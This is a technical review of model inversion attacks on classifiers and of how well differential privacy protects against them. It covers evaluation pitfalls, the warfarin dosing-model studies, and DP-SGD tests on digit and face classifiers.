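The last column of the table comes from a study in which Qiu and colleagues showed 160 people five real photographs of a person and asked them to pick the three reconstructions that looked most similar. People picked 56% of the images from the attack of Struppek and colleagues but 33% of those from PLG-MI, although the evaluation classifier rated the two attacks about equally. They picked 7% of the images from an attack with 73.5% accuracy, and 49% of those from one with 34.8% accuracy. Some of the difference is a preference for good pictures, since the attacks people picked most often use StyleGAN generators. The evaluation classifier may also have accepted many faces that look nothing like the person.

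In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed Gemini 2.0, a vision-language model, each reconstruction alongside four real photographs of the targeted person and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They did this for 27 combinations of attack, target model and dataset. On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, Struppek and colleagues' attack scored 91.4% with the usual evaluation classifier and 28.4% with Gemini. With a generator trained on museum portraits, the IF-GMI attack scored 72.5% with the classifier and 1.6% with Gemini.

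Attack accuracy a mixes two kinds of success. If s is the true share of good likenesses, t the rate at which the evaluation classifier accepts good likenesses, and f the rate at which it accepts bad ones, then

a = s · t + (1 − s) · f.

For an undefended ResNet-101, taking Gemini's answers as correct, s was 28.7%, t was 89.6% and f was 82.7%. Together these give the measured score of 84.7%, of which 59 percentage points came from faces that Gemini did not recognise. Because t and f are so close, the score depends very little on s.

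Ho and colleagues attribute the errors to adversarial examples, which can turn up even when the search is limited to realistic faces. Another network trained on the same photographs for the same task tends to respond to the same misleading patterns. As a control, the researchers gave random labels to photographs of strangers. The evaluation classifier agreed with about 1% of these labels, compared with 89% of the failed reconstructions. An evaluator with a very different architecture still agreed with 74% of the failed reconstructions.

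A more ordinary explanation for part of the gap is that Gemini had to decide whether two faces belong to the same person, while the evaluation classifier only has to pick which of 530 people a face most resembles. It can label a face with Anna's hair, jaw and colouring as Anna even if nobody would mistake that face for her. So some of the "false" successes are partial leaks. The strangers' photographs can't separate the two explanations, because nobody had optimised them to match a label.

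Gemini makes mistakes too, so Ho and colleagues compared both methods with human judgement. Four people rated each of 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The evaluation classifier accepted 43.7% of the faces that people had rejected. Gemini accepted 15.1% of them, though another table in the same paper gives 22.9%, and it accepted 95% of the faces that people had accepted. It wrongly matched real photographs of different people only 4.4% of the time, so it too is less reliable on reconstructions.

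For 22 of the 23 undefended combinations, the error rate that Ho and colleagues computed from Gemini's answers is higher than the 43.7% from the human comparison. Leaving out the 85 faces on which people disagreed probably explains some of the gap, because an evaluator is most likely to wrongly accept borderline faces. The standard score clearly overstates leakage, but the human comparison gives less reason than the headline rates of up to 99% to think that nearly all the reported leakage is false.

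Scoring errors affect some models more than others, which makes them matter more to someone testing a defence. The next table gives results from Ho and colleagues for ResNet-101 networks trained on FaceScrub, all under the attack of Struppek and colleagues. Skip connections are links that let a signal bypass some of a network's layers.

| Training of the target model | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, evaluation classifier | Attack accuracy, Gemini | Good likenesses the classifier rejected |
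|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.9% | 84.7% | 28.7% | 10.4% |
| Training only the later layers | 92.5% | 34.2% | 25.1% | 57.1% |
| Some skip connections removed | 93.0% | 43.5% | 19.5% | 45.1% |
| Negative label smoothing | 92.2% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 69.4% |

Training only the later layers cut the standard score by more than 50 points but cut Gemini's by less than 4. Most of the apparent protection came from the evaluation classifier, which stopped responding to the attack's patterns and also rejected more than half of the good likenesses. This defence ranks above removing skip connections on the standard score but below it on Gemini's.

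DP-SGD could cause the same illusion. Clipping and noise change which features a network relies on, so a private model's reconstructions may carry over less well to an evaluation classifier trained without them. Ho and colleagues did not test a model trained with DP-SGD. Until someone does, a tester should measure the evaluator's error rates separately for each privacy budget instead of correcting every score with rates from the undefended model.

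### Likenesses that the evaluator misses

Smith and colleagues scored the same saved images with two evaluation classifiers, a standard Inception-v3 and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alters each image by tiny amounts chosen to cause a mistake, then teaches the network the right answer. This pushes the network to rely on features that a person can see.

Reconstructions from a target model that had undergone strong adversarial training scored 0.430 with the standard evaluator and 0.901 with the adversarially trained one. Reconstructions from the undefended model scored 0.823 and 0.463, respectively. The adversarially trained target therefore leaks about half as much as the undefended one by the standard evaluator, but about twice as much by the adversarially trained evaluator.

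Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth. Ho and colleagues' results give some reason to prefer the lower score for the undefended model, because Gemini recognised only 30% of the faces from a comparable ResNet-152 under the same attack. On CelebA, though, the undefended model's score changed little, from 0.459 to 0.518. The adversarially trained evaluator also classifies fewer real photographs correctly (93.3% against 96.9% on FaceScrub and 83.4% against 91.2% on CelebA), so it probably misses some good likenesses for that reason alone.

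A tester should use at least two evaluators trained in different ways. A drop in attack accuracy at a given privacy budget is much more believable if it appears with both evaluators than with only one.

Face verification offers another check that does not depend on the private labels at all. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), which studies the reconstruction of faces from stored face templates, counts a reconstruction x̂ as a success if

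f(x̂) · f(x) / ( ‖f(x̂)‖ ‖f(x)‖ ) ≥ τ,

where x is a real photograph of the target and f is a face-recognition network that the attack did not use. The threshold τ is the point where the network wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. The paper uses two such networks, ArcFace with τ = 0.1051 and AdaFace with τ = 0.1111, and averages their success rates.

People are still the best judges of whether a face is recognisable, and asking them is feasible. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) recruited 4,240 participants to judge reconstructions of FaceScrub's 530 people, or eight participants for each person. Doing that for two dozen target models would be expensive, so it would be sensible to have people rate a few hundred images from each model and use a vision-language model to rate the rest. Ho and colleagues paid about $21 to have Gemini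 rate 71,880 images.

The wording of the question affects the scores, though, which varied by about 3 points around an average of 29% across three phrasings. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer 80% of questions about matching pairs until Ho and colleagues removed references to identity from the prompt. Each question also contains real photographs of the person, so a company testing a model of its customers should run the vision-language model on its own machines.

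### Baselines

An attack accuracy of 17% could be alarming or meaningless, depending on what an attacker would score without the target model.

Chance is the lowest baseline. With 1,000 equally likely labels, it is 0.1% for top-1 accuracy and 0.5% for top-5. On MNIST's ten digits it is 10% and 50%, so top-5 accuracy is nearly useless there. For face verification, chance is the rate at which the network accepts strangers at the chosen threshold, which the tester can measure by scoring photographs of people who are not in the private data.

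To get the prior-only baseline for an attack that starts with no information about the target, the tester draws faces from the generator, assigns them to labels at random and scores them. The score should be close to chance. If it is clearly higher for some people, the public photographs may include them.

The baseline matters much more when the attacker starts with partial information. When Zhang and colleagues hid the centre of each face, the prior-only method scored 34% and the attack scored between 78% and 82%, depending on the target network. The model therefore contributed 44 to 48 percentage points. If a private version of the model brought the attack down from 82% to 58%, it would remove half of what the attacker had gained from the model, even though the attack's score would fall by less than a third.

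The third baseline is the same attack, tuned equally well, on the model trained without differential privacy. If the attack does worse on the private model, the cause could be the privacy mechanism or the private model's lower accuracy. Separating the two requires also attacking a non-private model with the same accuracy as the private one.

### Sampling error

Suppose the tester attacks 100 people, makes one reconstruction of each, and the evaluation classifier recognises 17. Another 100 people from the same population would probably give a slightly different number. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% interval from about 10% to 26%. The Wilson method, which *From Measurement to Mitigation* uses, is easier to compute. For a success rate p on n labels and z = 1.96, its limits are

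[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ),

which gives 10.9% to 25.5%. To narrow the interval to about 3 points on either side, the tester would need around 600 people, more than FaceScrub contains.

With intervals this wide, a comparison can miss a real difference or show a false one. If the attack recovered 28 people from the unprotected model and 17 from the private one, using independent groups of 100, the 95% interval for the difference would run from just below 0 to about 22 points. Attacking the same 100 people both times is better. Suppose 13 of them were recovered from both models, 15 only from the unprotected one and 4 only from the private one. If the two models leaked equally, a split at least this uneven among those 19 people would occur only about 2% of the time.

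Making more pictures of each person helps less than it seems to. With 50 pictures of each of 100 people there are 5,000 images, and a calculation that treats them as independent gives an interval of 16% to 18%. But pictures of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. With m pictures per person and a correlation ρ between them, N pictures are worth only

N / ( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 5,000 pictures are worth 196, and the interval widens to 12% to 23%. The tester can avoid estimating ρ by resampling people instead of pictures.

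How successes are counted can change the score more than sampling error does. If each picture has a 17% chance of being recognised and the chances are independent, at least one of five pictures of the same person will be recognised 61% of the time. The share of pictures recognised therefore cannot be compared with the share of people recognised at least once, or with a score based only on the attack's best picture.

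None of these intervals covers the randomness of training, so the tester should report the spread between training runs separately.

### What a report of attack accuracy must state

- The number of labels attacked, how the tester chose them, and how many of them the target model never predicts.
- The number of reconstructions per label, any selection before scoring, and whether the score counts pictures or people.
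- The evaluation classifier's architecture, starting weights, training data and accuracy on held-out real photographs.
- Top-1 and top-5 accuracy, and a distance measured in the features of a separate face-recognition network.
- The scores from a second evaluator trained in a different way.
- The evaluators' error rates against human judges on a sample from each target model, with the exact question the judges answered.
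- Chance, the prior-only score, and the score of an equally well-tuned attack on an unprotected model.
- A confidence interval that treats people, not pictures, as the unit, and the spread across training runs.
- Example reconstructions drawn at random, next to real photographs of the same people.

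## Results on drug-dosing regression models

The 2014 warfarin study by Fredrikson and colleagues, which gave model inversion its name, was the first full test of differential privacy against the attack. It tested attribute inference on a linear model, before generative attacks existed. The study measured both how much an attacker gained from each private model and how much patients would be harmed if doctors used that model.

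### The dosing model and the attack

Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. An international consortium collected records of warfarin patients from 21 sites in nine countries. Each record lists the patient's age, height, weight, race, medical history, variants of the genes VKORC1 and CYP2C9, and stable dose. Fredrikson and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 2,644 of these patients and kept another 853 for validation. The regression predicts the stable dose as a weighted sum of the other attributes.

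The attacker can query the model and knows its typical error, how common each attribute value is among patients, and the target's stable dose. The attacker also knows either the target's basic demographics or everything except the two genes. The main goal is to guess VKORC1, which comes in three combinations: G/G, A/G and A/A. The attack has four steps:

1. List every possible patient record that agrees with the known attributes, letting the unknown ones take every value they can.
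2. Run each candidate record x through the model to get a predicted dose f(x).
3. Weight each candidate by how common its attribute values are, and by the probability that a patient with prediction f(x) really needs the target's dose y.
4. Add up the weights of all candidates that share a VKORC1 combination, and guess the combination with the largest total.

In symbols, the score of combination v is

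score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · Πᵢ pᵢ(xᵢ), summed over all candidates x that have combination v,

where pᵢ(xᵢ) is the frequency of one attribute value and π is the probability in step 3. For a linear regression, π is the height of a normal curve at y − f(x).

Suppose the target takes 42 mg a week and the attacker knows everything about them except this gene. The model predicts 44 mg for G/G, 34 mg for A/G and 26 mg for A/A, with a typical error of 8 mg. If the three genotypes are equally common, their probabilities are 57%, 35% and 8%. The attacker guesses G/G and has a 43% chance of being wrong.

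No attack does better on average than this one when the attacker knows only how common each value is separately. But it multiplies these frequencies as if the attributes were independent, so an attacker who also knew how common each combination of values is in each racial group could do better.

Against the unprotected model, the attack guessed the VKORC1 genotype correctly for up to 58% of the training patients. Always guessing the most common genotype would be right for 36%. A regression trained on the patient records to predict the genotype was only 5 percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, where about 75% of patients share one genotype, neither the attack nor the regression did better than always guessing that genotype.

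Anyone with a similar set of records could therefore have predicted VKORC1 without the dosing model. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) reports that black-box attribute inference rarely reveals anything that an attacker with the same knowledge of the population could not infer without the model. Its white-box attacks, however, reliably identified some records with the sensitive value, and differentially private training did not prevent that. The warfarin attacker had only frequencies, not a set of records, so the link between gene and dose came from the model.

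The attack was about 3 points more accurate on training patients than on validation patients. This gap estimates how much a patient's own record added to the risk, which is the only part of the risk that differential privacy limits. The remaining 19 or so points of the attack's 22-point gain come from a link between gene and dose that also holds for people outside the study.

### Two private mechanisms

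Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether differential privacy noise would help against model inversion. They used two published methods, each with δ = 0. Each patient has one record, so the privacy guarantee covers all of a patient's data in the dataset.

The functional mechanism adds noise to the function that the regression minimises, which is the total squared error. This error is a polynomial in the model's coefficients, and the numbers in that polynomial are sums over patients. The mechanism scales the data so that no patient can change these sums by more than a fixed amount, adds noise to the sums, and finds the model coefficients that minimise the noisy polynomial.

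Private projected histograms protect the data instead of the model. The method divides each numeric attribute into two ranges, counts the patients in each cell, adds noise to the counts, and publishes an artificial dataset that matches them. Anyone can then train a regression on this dataset. An attacker can guess a target's genes without inverting a model, by looking up which gene combination occurs most often among artificial patients who resemble the target.

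Fredrikson and colleagues generated 100 private histograms and 100 private regressions at each of five privacy budgets (ε = 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100). The histograms leaked more than the private regressions at every budget. Even at ε = 0.25, the attack predicted patients' VKORC1 genotype better than chance, and it was more accurate on training patients than on validation patients. The attack on the histograms reached about 63% accuracy at its best, more than the attack on the unprotected regression, because a histogram keeps correlations between patient attributes that a dosing formula leaves out.

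The private regressions stopped or nearly stopped the attack at small budgets. At ε = 1, the attack was about 5 points better than guessing and no more accurate on training patients than on others. The often repeated finding that a budget of 1 or less prevents this attack therefore applies to only one of the two mechanisms.

### What the noise would do to patients

Prediction error alone doesn't show whether a dosing model harms patients, because doctors adjust the dose after the first days. Fredrikson and colleagues therefore also ran simulated clinical trials, drawing patients from the validation set and simulating 90 days of treatment for each. One group started on a fixed 10 mg a day (the standard practice), a second on the dose predicted by the unprotected regression, and a third on the dose predicted by a private model. They used a published model of the body's response to estimate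 each patient's clotting time from day to day, and earlier medical data to convert clotting times into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

The table compares the private regressions with the fixed dose.

| ε | Attack on VKORC1 | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 1 | Little better than guessing | Higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death |
| 5 | More accurate on training patients than on others | Higher risk of stroke, bleeding and death |
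| 20 and 100 | Within about 5 points of the attack on the unprotected model | Lower risk of stroke and death, no significant change in bleeding |

At privacy budgets (ε) of 5 or less, the risk of death or another bad outcome was up to 1.26 times the risk under the fixed dose. Results for the histograms were much the same, except that bleeding did not increase significantly at ε above 1.

The fixed dose is a demanding comparison because it uses no patient data and so reveals nothing about anyone's genes. A clinic concerned about genetic privacy would do better to keep the fixed dose than to adopt a private model with ε of 5 or less. Budgets between 5 and 20 were not tested, but they probably wouldn't help either, since leakage rises with ε and was already noticeable at 5. Fredrikson told the University of Wisconsin's Institute for Discovery, in its article *Researchers Search for New Ways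 to Balance Big Data and Privacy*, "We couldn't strike a balance." The clinical harm was simulated, and nobody was using these models to treat patients.

### A better mechanism, and a better attack

The functional mechanism may have caused the failure by adding more noise than the guarantee requires. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, using the same data and the same split between training and validation patients. They used output perturbation, which trains the regression first and then adds noise to the coefficients.

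The noise has to hide the largest change that one patient could make to the coefficients. Wu and colleagues keep that change small by adding a penalty on large coefficients, which gives the error function a single, clearly curved minimum that one patient cannot move far. Replacing one patient's record moves the solution by at most

4ρ / (λn),

where n is the number of patients, λ is the strength of the penalty, and ρ limits how fast one patient's error can change as the coefficients change. More patients or a stronger penalty means less noise for the same ε, although too strong a penalty makes the model inaccurate.

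Output perturbation gave accurate dosing models even at ε = 0.1, while the functional mechanism needed an ε of at least 5 for similar accuracy. Output perturbation also led to much lower simulated risks of death, stroke and bleeding, which largely solved the clinical problem. Wu and colleagues then ran the inversion attack on the validation patients. The table lists four of their results, from the least to the most accurate model.

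| Private regression | ε | Mean squared error | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional mechanism | 0.2 | 22.57 | 35% |
| Output perturbation, 10% of the training data | 0.5 | 5.05 | 36% |
| Output perturbation, 90% of the training data | 0.5 | 2.9 | 40% |
| Output perturbation, best settings | 0.2 | 1.82 | 45% |

At ε = 0.2, the attack on the functional mechanism's model was 35% accurate, the same as guessing. With output perturbation at the same ε, attack accuracy was about 10 points higher. The two models in the middle rows use the same ε and mechanism but different numbers of patients, and the one trained on more patients was both more accurate and easier to invert. The model with the highest attack accuracy has a stricter privacy guarantee than either of them. In these four results, attack accuracy rose as the model's error fell, but did not consistently rise with ε.

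The best settings in the last row come from a search on the training data, and the stated ε does not cover that search. This probably matters little, because a version whose settings did not depend on the data had almost the same error and was about as easy to invert. The 45% is lower than the 58% in the 2014 study, but the 58% is for training patients and an attacker with the most background information.

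Wu and colleagues explain the pattern with three assumptions: a model's usefulness is measured by its expected error on new patients, the attack works against the best possible model, and the attack improves as a model's error approaches that of the best one. If all three hold, any private mechanism leaks more when it loses less accuracy or gets more data. They see no contradiction with differential privacy, because it is a property of the training process and the attack exploits the resulting model.

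The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the argument depends on it. It probably holds for their regression, because when the error function has one clearly curved minimum, a model with nearly the lowest error must have nearly the best coefficients, including the coefficient for VKORC1. Zhang and colleagues later proved a more general link between predictive power and inversion. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the mutual information penalty, repeated the warfarin attack on a newer private regression method called AdaSSP. They also found that more accurate models were easier to invert with either defence, averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

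A reviewer of *Efficient differentially private learning improves drug sensitivity prediction*, a paper on predicting how patients respond to drugs, asked whether its more accurate private models would be easier to invert. The reply was that a lower ε makes a model more robust, so the aim was to find the most accurate model at the smallest possible ε. But in the warfarin experiments, making a model more accurate at a given ε helped the attacker, so this finding should not be read as advice to use a smaller ε.

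### Protecting only the gene

Both mechanisms treat all attributes alike, although the attacker wants only one of them. In *Regression Model Fitting under Differential Privacy and Model Inversion Attack*, Wang, Si and Wu adapt the functional mechanism to divide the privacy budget between sensitive and non-sensitive attributes. The parts of the polynomial that involve the gene can then get a smaller share of the budget, and therefore more noise, than the parts for age or weight. They report that this prevents inversion and keeps the model useful.

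Splitting the privacy budget should work well when the model can predict without the sensitive attribute. Warfarin is a hard case because two genes, together with age and height, account for about 54% of the variation in dose. Noise that hides the link between VKORC1 and dose makes the genetic data less useful for predicting dose. The method also builds on the functional mechanism, which performed much worse than output perturbation at small budgets. A comparison with output perturbation at equal dosing error is needed to show that splitting the budget is worthwhile.

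### What carries over to image classifiers

The privacy budgets in these results do not transfer to networks trained on faces. A budget of ε = 0.2 stopped the attack under one mechanism but not under another, so the threshold of 1 cannot be used to predict what budget a face network would need. Budget splitting does not transfer either, because it needs a column of data to protect, and no single group of pixels in a photograph contains the identity. The warfarin guarantee is also stronger than a record-level guarantee for faces, because it covers a whole patient rather than one of a person's thirty photographs.

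Output perturbation is not available for deep networks, so developers use DP-SGD instead. Jayaraman and Evans (2019) explain in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* that the analysis behind output perturbation needs an error function with a single curved minimum, which a deep network doesn't have. The lack of a single minimum also weakens Wu and colleagues' third assumption, because two networks can be equally accurate with very different parameters. For example, the network that Smith and colleagues made easy to fool was about as accurate as their undefended one but leaked far less.

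One lesson does apply to DP-SGD, which is that the same ε can correspond to different amounts of noise. Jayaraman and Evans point out that tighter privacy accounting lets a developer reach the same ε with less noise, and so with less protection. Better training methods also let a model learn more from the data at the same ε, as De and colleagues' method did on CIFAR-10. If image classifiers behave like the dosing models, a well-trained private network will be easier to invert than a poorly trained one with the same ε.

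## Results on image classifiers

Most researchers who attacked privately trained image classifiers used handwritten digits because digit classifiers, unlike face classifiers, stay accurate under strong privacy. Nearly all of these attacks succeeded. The few published tests on faces found that private models leak less than ordinary ones, but the best documented test used a privacy budget in the millions.

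### Handwritten digits

Zhang and colleagues wanted to attack private face classifiers but found it hard to train useful ones, so they tested differential privacy on MNIST instead. The private data were the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker trained the generator on the digits 5 to 9. The target model was a plain network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. They trained one model without noise and four with noise multipliers of 0.694, 0.92, 3 and 28, which gave ε = 9.89, 4.94, 0.98 and 0.10 at δ = 0.00001. Each model was trained for 40 passes over the data with batches of 256 and a clipping limit of 1.5.

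The attacker had a private picture with its centre blocked out and knew which digit it showed. The attack searched for a centre that made the target model confident in that digit. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 640 pictures, with five random starts for each, and scored the results using a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST's test images. The prior-only baseline filled in the centre using only the public digits.

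The attack beat this baseline at every budget, including ε = 0.10. Lowering ε did little to stop it, and attack accuracy rose when ε fell from about 1 to 0.1. Zhang and colleagues concluded that differential privacy is "of little avail" against their attack.

You would expect this result for digits from the arithmetic of group privacy. The private data contained about 7,000 pictures of each digit, so a batch of 256 held about 51 of each. If the clipped gradients of those 51 pictures all point the same way, they can push the model by 1.8 standard deviations of the noise in a single step at ε = 0.10, and by roughly 130 over the 5,000 steps of the run. By a similar calculation, Anna's thirty photographs could push it by about 8 at ε = 1. A strongly private digit classifier can therefore still learn what a 3 looks like. The experiment confirms that a record-level guarantee does not hide a class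 with thousands of examples, but it can't show what happens to a class with thirty.

Blocking out the centre makes the test harder to interpret, because the attacker can see the outer strokes and knows which digit it is. A person could complete most of these digits without any model. The score also doesn't measure whether the restored centre matches the original handwriting. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder version on a model trained without differential privacy, where the attacker saw no part of the image and the private digits were 5 to 9. The attack recovered 80% of the digits, while the prior-only method was close to random guessing. That version would have been a better test of the private models.

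The rise in attack accuracy at the smallest budget might not be an effect of privacy. Zhang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 for the model at ε = 0.10, to keep training stable. Sampling error is larger than it would be for 640 independent pictures, because the pictures show only five digits. If attack successes on the same digit have a correlation of 0.1, the 640 pictures give about as much information as 47 independent ones, and an attack accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

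This attack succeeded on face classifiers, but all of them were trained without differential privacy. The private models, on which DP-SGD failed to prevent the attack, recognised digits. The survey by Demelius and colleagues merges these two results when it describes the attack as one on face recognition that DP-SGD could not prevent.

The weaker pixel search in Zhang's dissertation also succeeded against digit classifiers with record-level privacy.

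### A survey of human judges

The attacker in *GAMIN* has much less information. They have no public pictures and know only the target model's input size and list of labels, not its design. They train two networks at the same time, a surrogate that learns to imitate the target model's outputs and a generator that learns to produce images that the surrogate assigns to the chosen label. An attack on one digit takes about 320,000 queries on average. The attacker then generates 1,000 images and filters them into a single cleaned-up picture.

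Thirteen people looked at the results and said which digit they saw, with "unable to decide" counted as a wrong answer. In the attack on an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 100 units, they named the right digit 49% of the time. Everyone recognised the 3, but only one person recognised the 9.

They then trained the same network with DP-SGD at ε = 2.9 and δ = 0.00001, which lowered its test accuracy from 91% to 89%. From a repeat of the survey, they concluded that differential privacy does not seem to prevent the attack from succeeding. They published the survey answers for the private model as a plot and gave numbers only for the attack's internal statistics:

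| Statistic | Ordinary model | Private model, ε = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| How closely the surrogate imitates the target (1 is perfect) | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Share of generated images that the surrogate assigns to the right digit | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Convergence score (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The surrogate copied the private model as well as it copied the ordinary one, while the convergence score doubled. Neither measure shows whether a person can read the digit. On the ordinary model, the attack on the digit 9 had a convergence score of 0.08, as good as the average, but almost nobody recognised the picture it produced.

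The survey was too small to detect a moderate effect. Recognition varied so much between the ten digits that a 95% interval for the 49% average runs from about 25% to 73%. It also varied greatly with the design of the network. People recognised 55% of the digits reconstructed from the simplest network, which had no hidden layer, but only 21% from a network with two convolutional layers. The attack was therefore close to failing on the kind of network that developers use for images, even without differential privacy.

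### Training on the output of a private generator

A developer can also train a generator with differential privacy, then train an ordinary classifier on its output. The generator's privacy guarantee also covers the classifier, because later computation cannot weaken it. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Data Generative Models*, built two such generators with DP-SGD and attacked the digit classifiers trained on their output.

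One generator is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then restores the image from the code. It was trained on the private images, then the half that restores images was discarded and the half that compresses them, the encoder, was published. Another party can run its own public images through the encoder and train a classifier on the codes. The other generator is a set of variational autoencoders, one for each digit, which produce new images from random numbers.

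The 2015 pixel-search attack nearly recovered an image of the digit 0 from a single-layer network with ordinary training. It recovered nothing recognisable from a classifier trained on codes at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, but a classifier trained on generated images was still vulnerable. Both of these classifiers have a differential privacy guarantee, so Chen, Xiang and colleagues conjectured that distorting the training data stops inversion, while differential privacy protects only membership. They also list DP-SGD as not robust to inversion, but give no figures.

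The conjecture fits the results, but they tried to recover only one digit and judged the result by eye. They also did not adapt the attack. The classifier takes codes as input, so searching its inputs can only find a code, which a person would not recognize as an image. But the encoder is public, and anyone who wants to classify a new image has to run it through the encoder first. An attacker could therefore join the two networks and search for an image whose code the classifier accepts as a 0. This would probably work better than the attack they tried, and it would need only what they had already published.

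*Federated Generative Privacy* (2019) describes a similar experiment on faces. The researchers trained a generator across many devices, used its artificial faces to train a classifier of CelebA attributes, and then attacked the classifier with the 2015 method. OpenFace, a face-recognition program, found a face in only 1.2% of the reconstructions and matched 0.1% to the real person. This is weak evidence of protection, because an attribute classifier has no label for any single person. Even a perfect inversion of a label such as "wears glasses" would show a mixture of thousands of people. The privacy guarantee also isn't comparable with the other budgets here, because it is an estimate of the average privacy loss, which the researchers found to be much smaller than the usual worst-case ε.

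### Recovering an input from the model's output

Lomurno and Matteucci (2022), in *On the utility and protection of optimization with differential privacy*, study a different attack, also called model inversion, that reconstructs an image from the model's output for that image. The attacker freezes the target model and trains a second network to turn its outputs back into the original images. A stronger attacker can use the signals inside one of the model's layers instead. They score the attack by the mean squared error between the original and the reconstruction, so a lower error means a better attack.

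They trained a simple convolutional network on CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) at ε = 2, 4 and 8 with δ = 0.00001. For comparison, they also trained it with two common methods against overfitting. Dropout switches off random units during training, and an L2 penalty, applied here to the last layer, discourages large weights. The accuracy and membership columns below are for CIFAR-10, and the last column is an average over the three datasets. In the membership column, 0.5 means the attacker is guessing.

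| Training | Test accuracy | Membership inference (AUC) | Change in reconstruction error from the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4% | 0.689 | |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 53.6% | 0.536 | −15.8% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 4 | 53.8% | 0.545 | −18.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 51.8% | 0.527 | −17.7% |
| Dropout | 69.2% | 0.571 | −1.8% |
| L2 penalty | 64.9% | 0.619 | +73.8% |

DP-SGD brought membership inference close to random guessing, as expected from its privacy guarantee. But it also made images easier to reconstruct from the model's output. For the first few layers, reconstruction error rose or fell by less than 5%.

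Lomurno and Matteucci measured the error on test images, which the model never trained on. Differential privacy guarantees nothing about such images, so this result isn't evidence about Anna's face. The attack measures how much a model's output reveals about the picture someone submits. Private models may reveal more because they are less confident. An ordinary network that gives "ship" a probability of 0.999 reveals little beyond the label, whereas a network that spreads its probability over several labels gives a rough description of the picture. The result for the L2 penalty complicates this explanation, since a penalty on the last layer should also make the probabilities more even. Perhaps it made them so even that they contained hardly any information.

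The private models were also inaccurate for their privacy budgets. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, their accuracy was about 28 percentage points lower than that of the network De and colleagues trained without public data. A better-trained private network might respond differently to the attack.

*One Parameter Defense* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2022) applies differential privacy to the confidence scores that a trained model returns, so no new model has to be trained. Its ε describes the randomness of an answer, not the influence of a training record, so it cannot be compared with DP-SGD privacy budgets.

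### Choosing a budget by attacking the model

*An Attack-Based Evaluation Method for Differentially Private Learning Against Model Inversion Attack* (Park, Hong and Seo, 2019) proposes choosing ε by experiment rather than from theory. It relates the probability that an inversion attack succeeds to the strength of the privacy guarantee, and uses a neural network instead of a survey of people to decide whether an attack has succeeded. A developer with a working attack can then look for a privacy budget at which attacks mostly fail and the model is still useful.

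Demelius and colleagues describe a face-recognition study of this design, apparently the same one. They say that even a budget as high as ε = 8 gave some protection compared with ordinary training. The result on digits was the opposite, and class size could explain the difference. A face collection has at most a few dozen photographs of each person, and noise too weak to hide 7,000 pictures of a 3 may well hide those.

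The face model's accuracy at ε = 8 matters as much as the attack's success, because face classifiers lose a lot of accuracy at such budgets, as those of Bernau and colleagues did. It isn't surprising that an attacker cannot recover people's faces from a model that has trouble recognising them.

A budget chosen this way is only as reliable as the attack used to choose it. Most of the strong generative attacks appeared after 2019, so an ε that stopped earlier attacks may not stop newer ones. The budget also doesn't carry over between training methods, as the warfarin results showed. Testing several budgets on the real private data adds to the total ε.

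### Face classifiers with a budget in the millions

*Robust Privacy*, in which researchers at 360 AI Security Lab propose their own defence, seems to contain the only test from 2025 or 2026 of a generative attack on DP-SGD face classifiers. The target was FaceNet64, a face-recognition network trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA. The researchers attacked the first 100 labels with the label-only attack of Kahla and colleagues, and scored the results with a larger FaceNet trained on the same people.

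For the private versions, they replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation and trained for 50 passes with batches of 64, a clipping limit of 10 and noise multipliers from 0.01 to 0.05. They compared these with two defences that change only the model's answers. In randomised response, the server usually returns the predicted label and otherwise returns a random other label. Their own defence uses randomised smoothing, where the server adds random noise to each of 100 copies of the submitted image, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

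| Defence | Setting | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% | 73% |
| DP-SGD | Noise multiplier 0.01, ε = 115 million | 97.3% | 44% |
| DP-SGD | More noise, ε of at least 3.25 million | 61.7% | 17% |
| Randomised response | Correct label kept 95% of the time | 95.4% | 71% |
| Smoothing | Noise 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing | Noise 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing | Noise 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |

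DP-SGD reduced the attack's success rate. With 100 labels, the 95% interval is 64% to 81% for the ordinary model and 35% to 54% for the private model with the least noise, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The noise may not account for the whole reduction, because the private models also used clipping and a different kind of normalisation, and no tested model had those two changes without noise.

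These budgets provide no useful privacy guarantee, since at ε = 3.25 million the factor e^ε has about 1.4 million digits. The researchers acknowledge this, and argue that no moderately sized network can have both a meaningful ε and acceptable accuracy on a task like this. But their recipe makes the tradeoff worse than necessary, because they used small batches and describe no public pretraining, which helped De and colleagues most. With enough noise to bring ε down to roughly 2, the same recipe would probably produce a model that recognises almost nobody.

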